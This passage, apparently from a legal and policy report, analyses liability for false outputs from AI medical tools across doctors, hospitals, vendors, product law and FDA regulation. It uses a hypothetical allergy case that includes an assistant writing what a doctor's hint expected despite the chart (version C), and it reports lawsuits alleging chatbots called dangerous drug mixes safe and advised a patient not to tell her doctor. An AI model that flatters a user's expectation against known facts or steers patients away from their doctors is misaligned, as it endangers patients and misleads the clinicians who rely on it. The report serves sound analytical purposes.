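A false line is much harder to catch when it agrees with everything else on the screen. If the assistant drew the allergy line, medication list and visit history from the same incomplete data, comparing them proves very little. Sometimes only the patient can spot the problem. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, reported on a woman who found a fabricated claim about drug use in a medical letter. The doctor who had spoken to her could have checked the letter against what she said, but another doctor reading it a year later would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

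Competent doctors miss AI errors too. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, worked through six fictitious cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in one group's advice, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. A defence lawyer could use this to argue that reasonable doctors miss such errors, while the patient's lawyer could argue that doctors now have good reason to check AI advice. Because the study is small and the model is old, the trial alone should be weak evidence for either side.

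For the allergy case, the check is cheap and the possible harm is severe, which makes the doctor's position weak in all three versions.

In **Version A**, the assistant filled a gap. If the hospital's software had failed to pass on the allergy list, the chart would still have shown the penicillin allergy. If nobody had ever recorded the allergy, the chart would have shown a blank, and a competent doctor would have asked the patient. The doctor's best defence is that no check would have worked, for example because the patient was unconscious and had no relatives present. The claim might then fail on causation, although the patient's lawyer could still argue that a careful doctor would have chosen another antibiotic.

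In Version B, the chart listed the allergy and the assistant overlooked it. Opening the chart would have revealed the error, so the patient has little difficulty proving causation.

In Version C, the chart is the same as in B, and the same check would have worked. But the doctor may be worse off for having supplied the hint. Someone who tells an assistant what to find and then relies on the finding has not really checked anything, and a jury could see that in the record of the conversation. The hint would be just as damaging if the assistant had ignored it and overlooked the allergy, so the model's knowing falsehood adds nothing to the case against the doctor.

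### Signing what the AI wrote

A clinician who uses an AI scribe usually reviews and signs the draft, which then becomes the clinician's own record. Brady's experts say that clinicians are responsible for mistakes in their notes whether or not they used AI. According to WJLTA, courts have recognized a professional duty to prepare competent medical records, and have found causation where a documentation failure led to a wrong-site or unnecessary operation. A doctor who signs a note that falsely says "no known drug allergies" can therefore be liable for a reaction months later under someone else's care.

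Vendors' instructions may make a malpractice claim easier to prove. The Supreme Court of South Dakota once upheld a jury instruction that treated a doctor's departure from a drug manufacturer's instructions as evidence of negligence. If an AI scribe's manual tells clinicians to review every note before signing, a patient's lawyer could make a similar argument about a doctor who didn't.

A clinician who signs an AI output they know is false cannot claim to have relied on it. Suppose a doctor remembers the patient mentioning a penicillin allergy, sees "no known drug allergies" in the draft and signs anyway to get home on time. The doctor has then knowingly made a false statement, however the AI produced the draft. The doctor could hardly dispute breach, and their knowledge may also support punitive damages or a fraud claim. A doctor who signs without reading is careless but lacks that knowledge.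 The difference matters little for ordinary malpractice, where carelessness is enough.

Medical boards largely take the same view of responsibility. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors, adopted guidance in April 2024 that leaves responsibility with the doctor who chooses to use an AI tool. The Federation expects doctors to be able to explain why they followed or departed from an AI's recommendation. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organization, is more protective of its members. In its first AI policy, in June 2018, the AMA promised to explore the legal implications (Griffin, 2021, *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Health Care*). Its November 2023 principles call for limits on doctors' liability for using AI.

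Doctors may eventually face legal risk for avoiding AI, too. *When the Patient Gets the Preview*, from the MPL Association, a trade group for medical liability insurers, warns that patients' lawyers may criticize some doctors for relying on AI and others for failing to use it. It cites a March 2026 AMA report that more than 80% of physicians use generative AI professionally. If competent doctors routinely use a tool, and use it well, a court could eventually treat its use as part of the standard of care. This would probably happen one task at a time, and doctors would still be responsible for using the tool sensibly.

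### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

In American malpractice trials, juries decide whether a doctor acted reasonably. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested how AI affects that judgment in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They gave US adults a story about a patient with ovarian cancer, in which the hospital's AI recommended either a standard dose of chemotherapy (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The doctor either followed the advice or rejected it and gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. The analysis covered 1,356 people and excluded the roughly one third of those who finished but failed the comprehension checks.

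Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included the physicians because German courts routinely appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

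| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints the third figure for German physicians as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

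All four groups judged a doctor more favorably for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it, though in the US samples the gap shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, it made little difference whether the doctor accepted or rejected it. This is better for doctors than the doctrine suggests, since doctors are supposed to be most exposed to liability when they accept an AI's advice to give nonstandard treatment and it causes harm. In the stories where the doctor accepted the advice, it was wrong for the patient, but participants still mostly thought a reasonable doctor could have followed it.

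These ratings transfer poorly to the allergy case. A dose recommendation is a matter of judgment, and the doctor had no chart entry showing it was wrong. Tobia and colleagues also told participants that the AI had all the relevant regulatory approvals. Nobody in either experiment learned why the AI was wrong, so we can't tell from the results whether jurors would treat a fabrication differently from a knowing falsehood. Real jurors would also hear competing experts, which the participants did not.

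Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. When the abnormality was a brain bleed and the story mentioned no AI, just over 56% sided with the patient. The share was nearly three-quarters when the AI had found the bleed. It was half when the AI had also missed it, so the AI's error gave the radiologist only modest protection. When the AI had missed the bleed and the researchers told participants how often its "normal" results were wrong, the share fell to a third.

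The same group later tested whether a more careful routine helps. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (March 2026), 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI's result, compared with 74 of 140 when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The study is only indirectly relevant to false outputs because the AI was right. It does suggest that a doctor who can document an independent check will fare better than one who can't, even if the check failed.

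### The hospital's exposure

A hospital is liable for its employees' negligence at work, a rule called vicarious liability. If the doctor in the allergy case is an employee and was negligent, the patient can usually recover from the hospital as well. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, however. In that case, the patient generally has to show that the hospital presented the doctor as its own and that the patient relied on this, although courts differ on how much reliance they require. These claims rest on the doctor's negligence, so the model's internal state matters no more to them than it does to the claim against the doctor.

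The hospital itself can also be negligent. Courts already require hospitals to take reasonable care in checking the competence of the doctors they admit to their staff, and a patient could argue that choosing an AI calls for similar care. Judges may resist treating software like a doctor joining the staff, and the nearest precedents concern equipment. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a New Mexico appeals court refused to hold the hospital strictly liable for jaw implants that the surgeon had chosen. The court left open whether the hospital should have investigated the implants, and thought it unwise to require costly research that merely duplicated the work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). That reason for leniency is weaker for the many AI tools that the FDA never reviews.

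Hospitals also have to maintain what they buy. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, which Mello and Guha discuss, the claimants alleged that the hospital had harmed patients by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. They could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice, which in many states means fewer procedural requirements for the claimant.

The cause of an AI's mistake matters more in a claim about testing, because different tests expose different failures. A hospital could discover the failure in version A by giving the assistant records with blank allergy fields. It could discover B with a large enough set of records that list allergies. Version C appears only when the tester hints at an answer, so neutral questions would not reveal it. A patient's lawyer could argue that published research on sycophancy made it unreasonable to leave out leading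 questions. The hospital would still be testing outputs, so it wouldn't have to know whether the model represented the truth while writing something else.

Testing once is not enough if the vendor keeps changing the product. In version D, the vendor could start suppressing the warnings in an update after the hospital had finished its tests. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Mello advises hospitals to monitor the riskiest tools most closely and to record exactly which model version they are using. Without those records, a hospital may be unable to show which version produced the disputed line.

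Hospitals also decide how much time clinicians have to review the output. In one of Xu's hypothetical cases, clinicians nominally made the decisions but had accepted 99% of a mental health chatbot's "low-risk" ratings over the previous year. Courts have been reluctant to make hospitals supervise individual treatment decisions as they happen, but a claim that a hospital ignored a known pattern is more promising. A hospital that sees such a figure and changes nothing will find it hard to put all the blame on the last clinician who clicked "accept".

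### Does the patient have to know about the AI?

Doctors must obtain informed consent to treatment, which means disclosing the important risks and alternatives. Mello points out that patients who feel uninformed about the use of AI can add a consent claim to a malpractice claim. To win the consent claim, a patient usually has to show that the information was important enough to disclose and that disclosure would have led to a different choice. That would be difficult in the allergy case, since few patients would refuse antibiotics because software had summarized their chart. The more obvious complaint is that nobody asked about allergies. The consent claim would be stronger if the hospital knew that the assistant tended to turn blank fields into "none".

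The consent lawsuits over AI scribes so far concern privacy. A patient of Sharp HealthCare in San Diego sued in November 2025 after learning from his notes that a clinic had recorded his appointment, according to Becker's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. Ars Technica's *Californians sue over AI tool that records doctor visits* (2026) covers a similar suit against Sutter Health and MemorialCare. Van Alstin (2026) reported in November, in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, that a class action in Ohio accuses Dayton Children's Hospital of letting its vendor use recordings to improve products. These claims can succeed even if every note was accurate, and a patient who agrees to be recorded has not agreed to a careless note. The woman in Gefen's report had consented to AI transcription before the mushrooms appeared in her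 letter.

### Who pays under the vendor contract

The reason for the mistake can matter a good deal when the hospital and the vendor divide the costs. They can do this through an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover certain losses of the other. Mello and Guha suggest that developers should pay for errors in the model's output, and hospitals for errors caused by poor deployment or misuse.

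Under such a clause, the developer would probably pay for version B. It might also pay for version A if the record was truly blank, but it would blame the deployment if the hospital's interface had dropped the allergy list. In version C, the developer could call the doctor's hint misuse, and the hospital could reply that a product sold to doctors should handle doctors' expectations. The dispute would depend on the data the hospital sent and the words the doctor used. Both sides could establish these without examining the model's internal state, provided somebody kept the logs.

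The contract does not bind the patient, who can still sue the doctor and the hospital. An indemnity only entitles the hospital to reimbursement. It is worth little if the vendor has no money, so Mello and Guha also recommend minimum insurance requirements.

Vendors often use contracts to shift risk to hospitals and physicians. In *Sampson*, the court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer partly because the developer's license gave physicians responsibility for the final decision. A hospital that accepts similar wording may leave itself and its doctors as the main targets of lawsuits. In 2024, Mello advised hospitals to bargain over such disclaimers while many vendors were competing for their business. That advantage may since have weakened for the most popular products. Some developers have accepted the risk voluntarily. Digital Diagnostics, which sells an AI system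 that diagnoses diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance for the system and assumes liability for injuries arising from it.

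## Can a false output make an AI system a defective product?

Whatever the vendor contract says, a patient needs a separate claim to get compensation from the developer. Strict liability may appeal to the patient because it doesn't require proof that anyone was careless, but the patient still has to show that the AI system is a product, that it had a defect when the developer supplied it, and that the defect caused the injury. American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product, and a false sentence is an especially difficult case.

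### Product, service or speech?

Product liability law developed around physical goods. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often follow, gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products but doesn't define the term. Its successor, the Third Restatement, defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially. It adds that other things, such as electricity, qualify when their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. An AI developer can argue that it provides a service, in which case the claimant usually has to prove negligence, or that the harm came from words, which courts generally refuse to treat as products.

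In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court considered those different because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, much like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. A hospital's allergy summary seems closer to the chart than to the mushroom book, since a doctor reads it for a fact to act on.

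The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google.

The court found earlier decisions split. A California judge had called Facebook as a whole more like a service than a product. A federal judge in the same state had examined social media features separately, asking whether each alleged defect was closer to a fault in a physical object or to ideas and expression. In a Florida case, a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. The judge treated the app as a product because the claim didn't depend on the information in it.

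The *Garcia* court followed the Florida approach and held that the app is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia's design complaints included the lack of age checks and a reporting mechanism, the chatbots' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content.

The line between content and design is harder to draw when the complaint is that an answer was false. "No known drug allergies" is content, but the training and settings that make a model fill blank fields are design. The patient's lawyer will argue that the defect is the model's tendency to fill blanks, while the developer's lawyer will treat the claim as one about a single false statement. A court would probably accept the patient's argument for a clinical tool, because the tool's whole function is to produce accurate summaries, but *Garcia*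 doesn't settle the point. The European Union has largely avoided this dispute by expressly including software in its new Product Liability Directive.

The defendants in *Garcia* also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes them as saying that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful speech on this ground. The judge let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the output to video games and social media without explaining why words assembled by a language model express anything. The judge also drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to an AI tool.

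Some summaries overstate the order. Mealey's *Judge* (2025), for example, reported a ruling that the outputs are not protected speech, when the judge had only declined to hold that they are. In its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the free-speech group FIRE considers the judge's analysis cursory. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that such early wins may give claimants false hope. The speech defense looks weaker for an AI-generated hospital summary, because its reader wants the contents of a chart, but no court appears to have ruled on one.

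### What counts as a defect

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, like a crack in one bottle out of thousands. This category rarely fits software, because every hospital receives the same program and the randomness in a model's answers is part of the design. A hospital that received a corrupted copy could claim a manufacturing defect. A patient might also argue that any false line departs from the design because the developer intended every summary to be true. That argument would make every error a manufacturing defect, and a court would be more likely to compare the software with its specifications than with what the developer hoped it would do.

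A design-defect claim is more promising, and courts use two main tests to assess one. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The parties usually dispute whether the manufacturer could have adopted a safer design at a reasonable cost, and many states require the claimant to prove that such a design existed.

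California, where the lawsuits against OpenAI are pending, is more generous to claimants, who can use either test. Under its risk-utility test, once claimants show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. However, in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the consumer-expectations test to cases where jurors can judge the product's safety from everyday experience.

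A product can also be defective because its warnings are inadequate. The claimant has to show that the manufacturer knew or could have known of the risk, and that a better warning would have prevented the injury.

### Does it help that the system had the right answer?

Suppose one patient sues the developer over version A of the allergy case, where the record was blank and the assistant filled the gap. Another sues over version C, where the assistant registered the penicillin allergy but wrote what the doctor expected. The second patient seems to have the easier design claim, because the correct information was already in the system and a design that reported it was therefore feasible. An expert could test this by rerunning the same record without the doctor's hint and checking whether the allergy appears.

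The first patient has to describe a design that would have behaved differently when it found no allergy record. A design that searched other databases might have found the allergy if it was recorded in one of them. If nobody had recorded it anywhere, only a design that gave no answer would have helped, and only if the doctor had then asked the patient.

This is a reasonable argument, but it depends less on knowledge than it seems to. The second patient benefits from the entry in the chart, and the chart has the same entry in version B, where the assistant overlooked the allergy. An expert who reran the assistant on that record several times would probably get the right answer at least once. The patient could then argue that a more reliable design was feasible, without proving what the model represented when it wrote the false line.

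A claim that relies on the model's knowledge can be harder to prove when the fact comes from the model's training, because the claimant then has to show that the model had the fact. Chen and colleagues' work on drug names shows that researchers can sometimes establish this. They also retrained GPT-4o-mini to refuse misleading requests, which gives the claimant an example of a safer design.

A claimant can also challenge fabrication as a defect more easily than the argument assumes. Some models already decline to answer many questions that others guess at, so a developer can hardly call abstention impossible. For allergies, an even simpler design would copy the allergy field from the record and print "not recorded" when it is empty, without letting the language model write that line. This would have prevented the false line in A, B and C. A claimant who can point to such a design doesn't need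 to discuss whether the output was knowingly false. The difference between fabrication and knowing falsehood may matter more for information in free-text notes, which software can't copy so easily.

A feasible design can still be worse overall. In version C, the developer could cite Shapira and colleagues' evidence that reducing sycophancy can also make a model less willing to accept correct information. In version A, the developer might argue that doctors would stop reading "not recorded" if they saw it too often. That argument seems weak for allergies, because a doctor about to prescribe a penicillin needs to know that the allergy field is blank.

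Under the consumer-expectations test, the two claims look much more alike. A doctor who reads "no known drug allergies" expects the line to be accurate, and the patient is in equal danger whether the model invented it or wrote it despite evidence to the contrary. *Soule* is probably not a serious obstacle, since jurors can understand a false allergy line without technical knowledge of machine learning. If the ordinary users of a hospital's AI assistant are clinicians, an expert can testify about what they expect of it.

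The test might still favor the second patient slightly. Doctors have heard for years that language models fabricate information, so a developer could argue that users now expect some fabrication. It would be harder to argue that users expect a summary to contradict the record. But this also helps the patient in version B, so the useful distinction is again whether the information was in the record.

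### The developer in the allergy case

The injured patient never used the assistant, but courts generally let foreseeable bystanders bring strict liability claims. Florida's Supreme Court extended the doctrine to them in 1976. If the assistant counts as a product, the design dispute would probably look something like this:

| Version | The patient's best design claim | The developer's likely answer |
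|---|---|---|
| A: filled a gap | The assistant wrote "none" for a blank field | The hospital's software dropped the data, or the doctor would not have asked anyway |
| B: overlooked the entry | The model rewrote a line that the software could have copied | The assistant misses fewer entries than busy doctors do |
| C: followed the hint | A hint outweighed a plain entry in the chart | The doctor misused the assistant, and a less deferential one would reject good corrections |
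| D: suppressed warnings | The vendor chose the behavior that caused the injury | Doctors miss serious alerts when trivial ones swamp them |

The answer in version B is weaker than it looks because, even if the assistant is safer than an unaided doctor, the risk-utility test also compares it with a better assistant the developer could have built.

Version D gives the patient the strongest claim. The safer design is the product as it was before the vendor changed it, so it was clearly possible. The vendor may have had a good reason to cut trivial alerts, but hiding a severe penicillin allergy does not serve that purpose.

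Many vendors build their products on another company's model, and the patient may want to sue that company too. In *Garcia*, the court let the claim against Google proceed on the theory that Google made a component of the app, even though it had not distributed the app. A component supplier can be liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component and the integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and computing services without which the app "wouldn't be a product".

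By the same reasoning, the company behind the underlying model could be a defendant in version C if the tendency to defer came from that model. It would have a much better defense in version D if the vendor added the suppression on its own.

### Warnings, disclaimers and the doctor in between

Under the learned-intermediary rule, the manufacturer of a prescription drug or device can usually meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctor. Courts adopted the rule because the doctor knows the patient and decides on the treatment. Doctors don't prescribe AI summarizing assistants to patients, so the rule may not formally apply. But a court could easily reach a similar result, because the doctor uses the assistant and is the natural person to warn.

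The adequacy of the warning would then matter. A doctor warned only that "AI can make mistakes" learns almost nothing about which lines to check. A useful warning would be that the assistant may write "none" where the record is blank (version A) or agree with an expectation in the doctor's question (version C). A developer could not easily call either risk unknowable, given Kalai and colleagues' work on guessing and the published research on sycophancy. If the doctor received a specific warning and ignored it, the patient's failure-to-warn claim would be much weaker.

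The patient might still win on a design-defect claim. Under the Third Restatement, a warning is generally no substitute for a safer design that the manufacturer could reasonably have adopted. If software can copy the allergy field, a warning that doctors should double-check a generated version may not be enough.

Disclaimers and other contract terms generally don't protect a commercial seller from strict liability for physical injuries caused by a defective new product, and the patient in the allergy case agreed to no terms. But disclaimers may lower what ordinary users expect of the product, and in *Sampson* the license terms helped the developer defeat an ordinary negligence claim.

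### Federal law as a defense

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It doesn't protect a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A developer whose model invents an allergy status will struggle to show that someone else provided it. The defense is more plausible when the assistant accurately copies another clinic's mistake. Versions B and C are closer to the invented status, because what the model wrote differed from the source.

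*Garcia* is not an authority on Section 230, which the order doesn't mention. The defendants mainly argued about speech and whether the app was a product. Summaries that say the court rejected a Section 230 defense are wrong.

Preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law, matters more for regulated medical devices. In 1976, Congress barred states from imposing device requirements that differ from or add to federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court applied this bar to devices with premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Patients injured by these devices generally can't bring state design or warning claims unless the company violated a federal requirement that matches the state one.

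The FDA has cleared most AI devices by a different route, as substantially equivalent to existing devices. Under *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), this clearance generally doesn't preempt design claims. Device preemption doesn't apply to software that the FDA does not regulate as a device, including many AI scribes.

For an approved device, a patient could have a stronger case by proving that the product departed from what the FDA approved than by proving that the model knew the truth. If the vendor in version D had suppressed allergy warnings without a required approval for the change, the patient's claim might survive. If the FDA had approved a summarizer design with a known rate of fabrication, a claim that the summarizer should have abstained more often would probably fail.

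### Lawsuits by chatbot users

In published cases, no hospital patient has yet tested these rules against the developer of a language model. The current plaintiffs are users of consumer chatbots or their families. Some of the users had doctors, but no doctor reviewed the chatbot's output before the user acted on it. The learned-intermediary rule therefore gives the developers little help, and the cases are an imperfect guide to liability for hospital software. The descriptions of what the chatbots wrote are the plaintiffs' allegations.

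In *Garcia*, the plaintiff alleged that chatbots produced messages claiming they were real people and, in some cases, therapists. Her claims included strict liability, negligence, failure to warn, unfair trade practices and wrongful death. The court dismissed only her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. It held that the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. Her unfair trade practices claim, the closest to a claim about false output, survived because she alleged that her son believed the characters were real. In January 2026, news organizations reported that the defendants had agreed to settle.

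**Turner-Scott.** Leila Turner-Scott and her husband, Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on May 12, 2026. Their son Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died of an overdose in 2025. They allege that ChatGPT "actively recommended" combining the anti-anxiety drug Xanax with kratom, a supplement (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026), and called the combination safe (CBS News).

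This case comes closest to the argument about information already in the system. Gizmodo reports that, according to the parents, ChatGPT had warned Nelson that mixing drugs like Xanax with sedatives or opioids could be dangerous. Dupré reports in *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Medical Advice That Allegedly Killed College Student* that it allegedly never warned him the mix could be fatal. If these accounts are accurate, the model had produced a relevant warning and still gave advice that disregarded it. That is good evidence that a safer answer was feasible, but weaker evidence of a knowing falsehood, because the model may not have connected the general warning with this particular combination.

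The parents also rely on a document that, according to PPC Land, prohibited dissuading users from drug use. If OpenAI wrote that rule for its models, the parents can argue that the company chose the behavior, as the vendor did in version D. They want damages and an order pausing the rollout of ChatGPT Health. OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an older version that is no longer public, according to Particle.news' *Family Sues OpenAI Over Teen’s Overdose, Seeks to Halt ChatGPT Health*. The case appears to be at an early stage.

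The complaint in Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI*, filed in July 2026, gives the most detailed account of a design claim over false medical advice. Winters, a Florida pastor, alleges that ChatGPT told him his dizzy spells were not yet serious and encouraged him to stay in a recliner. It also allegedly told him that tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous". Hours later, on July 13, 2025, he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in his lungs caused by blood clots. His doctors said that immobility had probably brought it on.

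The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* describes Winters's suit as reportedly the first over harmful medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot, but Turner-Scott had sued two months earlier. Winters claims strict liability and negligence for both design and warnings, and unfair business practices. His lawyers list fabricated medical explanations among the design's risks and sycophancy among its defects, without choosing one as the cause of the false advice. They say the design fails both of California's tests for a design defect.

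Winters makes a concrete warning claim in his complaint, alleging that ChatGPT gave fewer reminders to consult a doctor as the conversations grew longer, leaving mainly a small label: "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." Other parts of the complaint are weaker. The consumer-expectations paragraph refers to delusions during a mental health crisis, but the case is about blood clots. His lawyers also cite Ramaswamy and colleagues' triage study, which tested ChatGPT Health, a product OpenAI launched after his injury.

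Winters bases his claim of unlicensed medical practice on a California rule that violating a safety statute can create a presumption of negligence, which the defendant must rebut. His lawyers cite two statutes. One, on AI systems that imply they hold a health care license, took effect in January 2026, almost six months after the embolism. The other, an older ban on unlicensed practice, avoids that timing problem, but a court would have to decide whether it applies to a company whose software gives advice. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has responded publicly that ChatGPT is not a doctor. The published accounts mention no ruling so far.

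David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, October 2026). He was hospitalized with mental health problems in 2025. He claims that OpenAI violated California law by giving medical advice without a license. OpenAI will probably argue that his decision to ignore his doctor caused the harm. He would answer that the chatbot's reassurance contributed to that decision. The suit is recent and has no reported decision.

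**Wan.** The parents of Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI and Altman in California in October 2026. Wan had taken the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine for several years. She was having trouble with her memory and speech, and worried that these problems would make it hard to find a new job. According to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026), ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule for stopping the drug over about 25 days and later accelerated it. It allegedly described her symptoms as part of recovery when she had seizures, and at one point advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. She died on February 12, 2026, of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

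Her family says that reducing the drug contributed to her death and that ChatGPT's suggestions amounted to the unlawful practice of medicine. The logs reportedly contain at least 158 questions about her concerns with tapering. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but usually did not. OpenAI can cite that occasional advice in its defense, though the family can also cite it to show that a safer response was available. If seizures were a foreseeable result of the schedule, calling them recovery was a dangerous falsehood, but the logs alone can't show whether the model internally represented the claim as false. There is no reported ruling in this case either.

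Another plaintiff, Michael Lines, alleges that ChatGPT validated his delusions before a suicide attempt, although he had repeatedly told it he was taking medication for bipolar disorder. His complaint is mainly about harmful encouragement rather than a false medical statement. Deccan Chronicle reports that OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing and that it trains ChatGPT to guide distressed users towards real-world support.

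The Turner-Scott, Winters and Lines cases all concern GPT-4o, so OpenAI may again emphasize that its newer models are safer. That could help the plaintiffs, because California's usual ban on using later safety improvements as evidence of fault doesn't apply to strict liability claims, and a jury could therefore hear about the newer safeguards. The plaintiffs would still have to show that those safeguards were feasible when GPT-4o was in use. Winters points out that OpenAI could already stop conversations over copyright requests, but recognizing a request for song lyrics is much easier than recognizing that a sore groin may be a sign of a blood clot.

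## What do medical device regulators do about false outputs?

Medical device regulators can demand evidence about a product before it injures anyone, and can make its developer fix or withdraw it afterwards. These powers cover only medical devices, and in the United States much of the hospital software that produces false statements doesn't count as a medical device. For software that is regulated as a device, the developer's duties depend on how likely a false output is and how badly it could hurt a patient. The reason for the falsehood matters mainly when the developer investigates what went wrong.

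### When software is a medical device

Under American law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the FDA judges that intention largely by what the maker claims. That definition alone would cover almost any software that advises doctors, so in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software, including administrative tools and some clinical decision support.

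The FDA explains how it reads the decision-support exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance that it issued on January 29 to replace a version only three weeks old. Software has to meet all four of these criteria to escape regulation:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
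3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The criteria come from the statute, so the FDA can change only its interpretation of them. In its 2022 guidance, the agency required software to offer more than one recommendation, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists among the guidance's more controversial points. The FDA now says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software is still legally a device, so the agency could reverse this policy without Congress.

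Congress also let the health secretary bring excluded software back under regulation by finding, after public comment, that a function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The test depends on the likely harm, regardless of why the software would cause it.

The table shows where four common products probably stand.

| Product | Usual position in the US | What could change it |
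|---|---|---|
| AI scribe that drafts notes | Probably not a device | Recommending a diagnosis or treatment |
| Record summarizer for doctors | Not a device if it meets all four criteria | Use in urgent decisions that leave no time to check |
| Diagnostic tool that reads scans | A device | Working only from a radiologist's written findings |
| General chatbot | Outside FDA oversight in practice | Marketing it to patients for diagnosis or treatment |

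The regulatory status of AI scribes is the least settled. Purely administrative software is not a medical device, but a scribe also selects which parts of a consultation are important. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the consultancy Innolitics says scribes are "possibly not" devices.

Summarizers have a stronger case for exemption from device regulation, because the FDA lists patient summaries, such as discharge papers, among the functions that meet the third criterion. It also lists warnings that a drug conflicts with a patient's allergy. The assistant in the amoxicillin case may therefore be unregulated, even though one wrong line from it could kill someone.

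The FDA treats software that makes medical recommendations to patients as a device, but commercial chatbots are currently outside its oversight, according to MedTech Dive. The usual explanation is that developers offer them for general purposes, even though many people use them for medical advice. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

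### Can a doctor review the basis for a generated answer?

The fourth criterion is the hardest for a language model to meet. At a March 2026 town hall, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the agency's Aneesh Deoras said a function based on a language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations.

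Xu argues that generative models fail this requirement. Their answers come from a long series of token probabilities that no doctor can inspect, and any explanation they give is also generated text. A citation may be invented, or it may be real but not support the claim. The screen also usually doesn't show how uncertain the model was.

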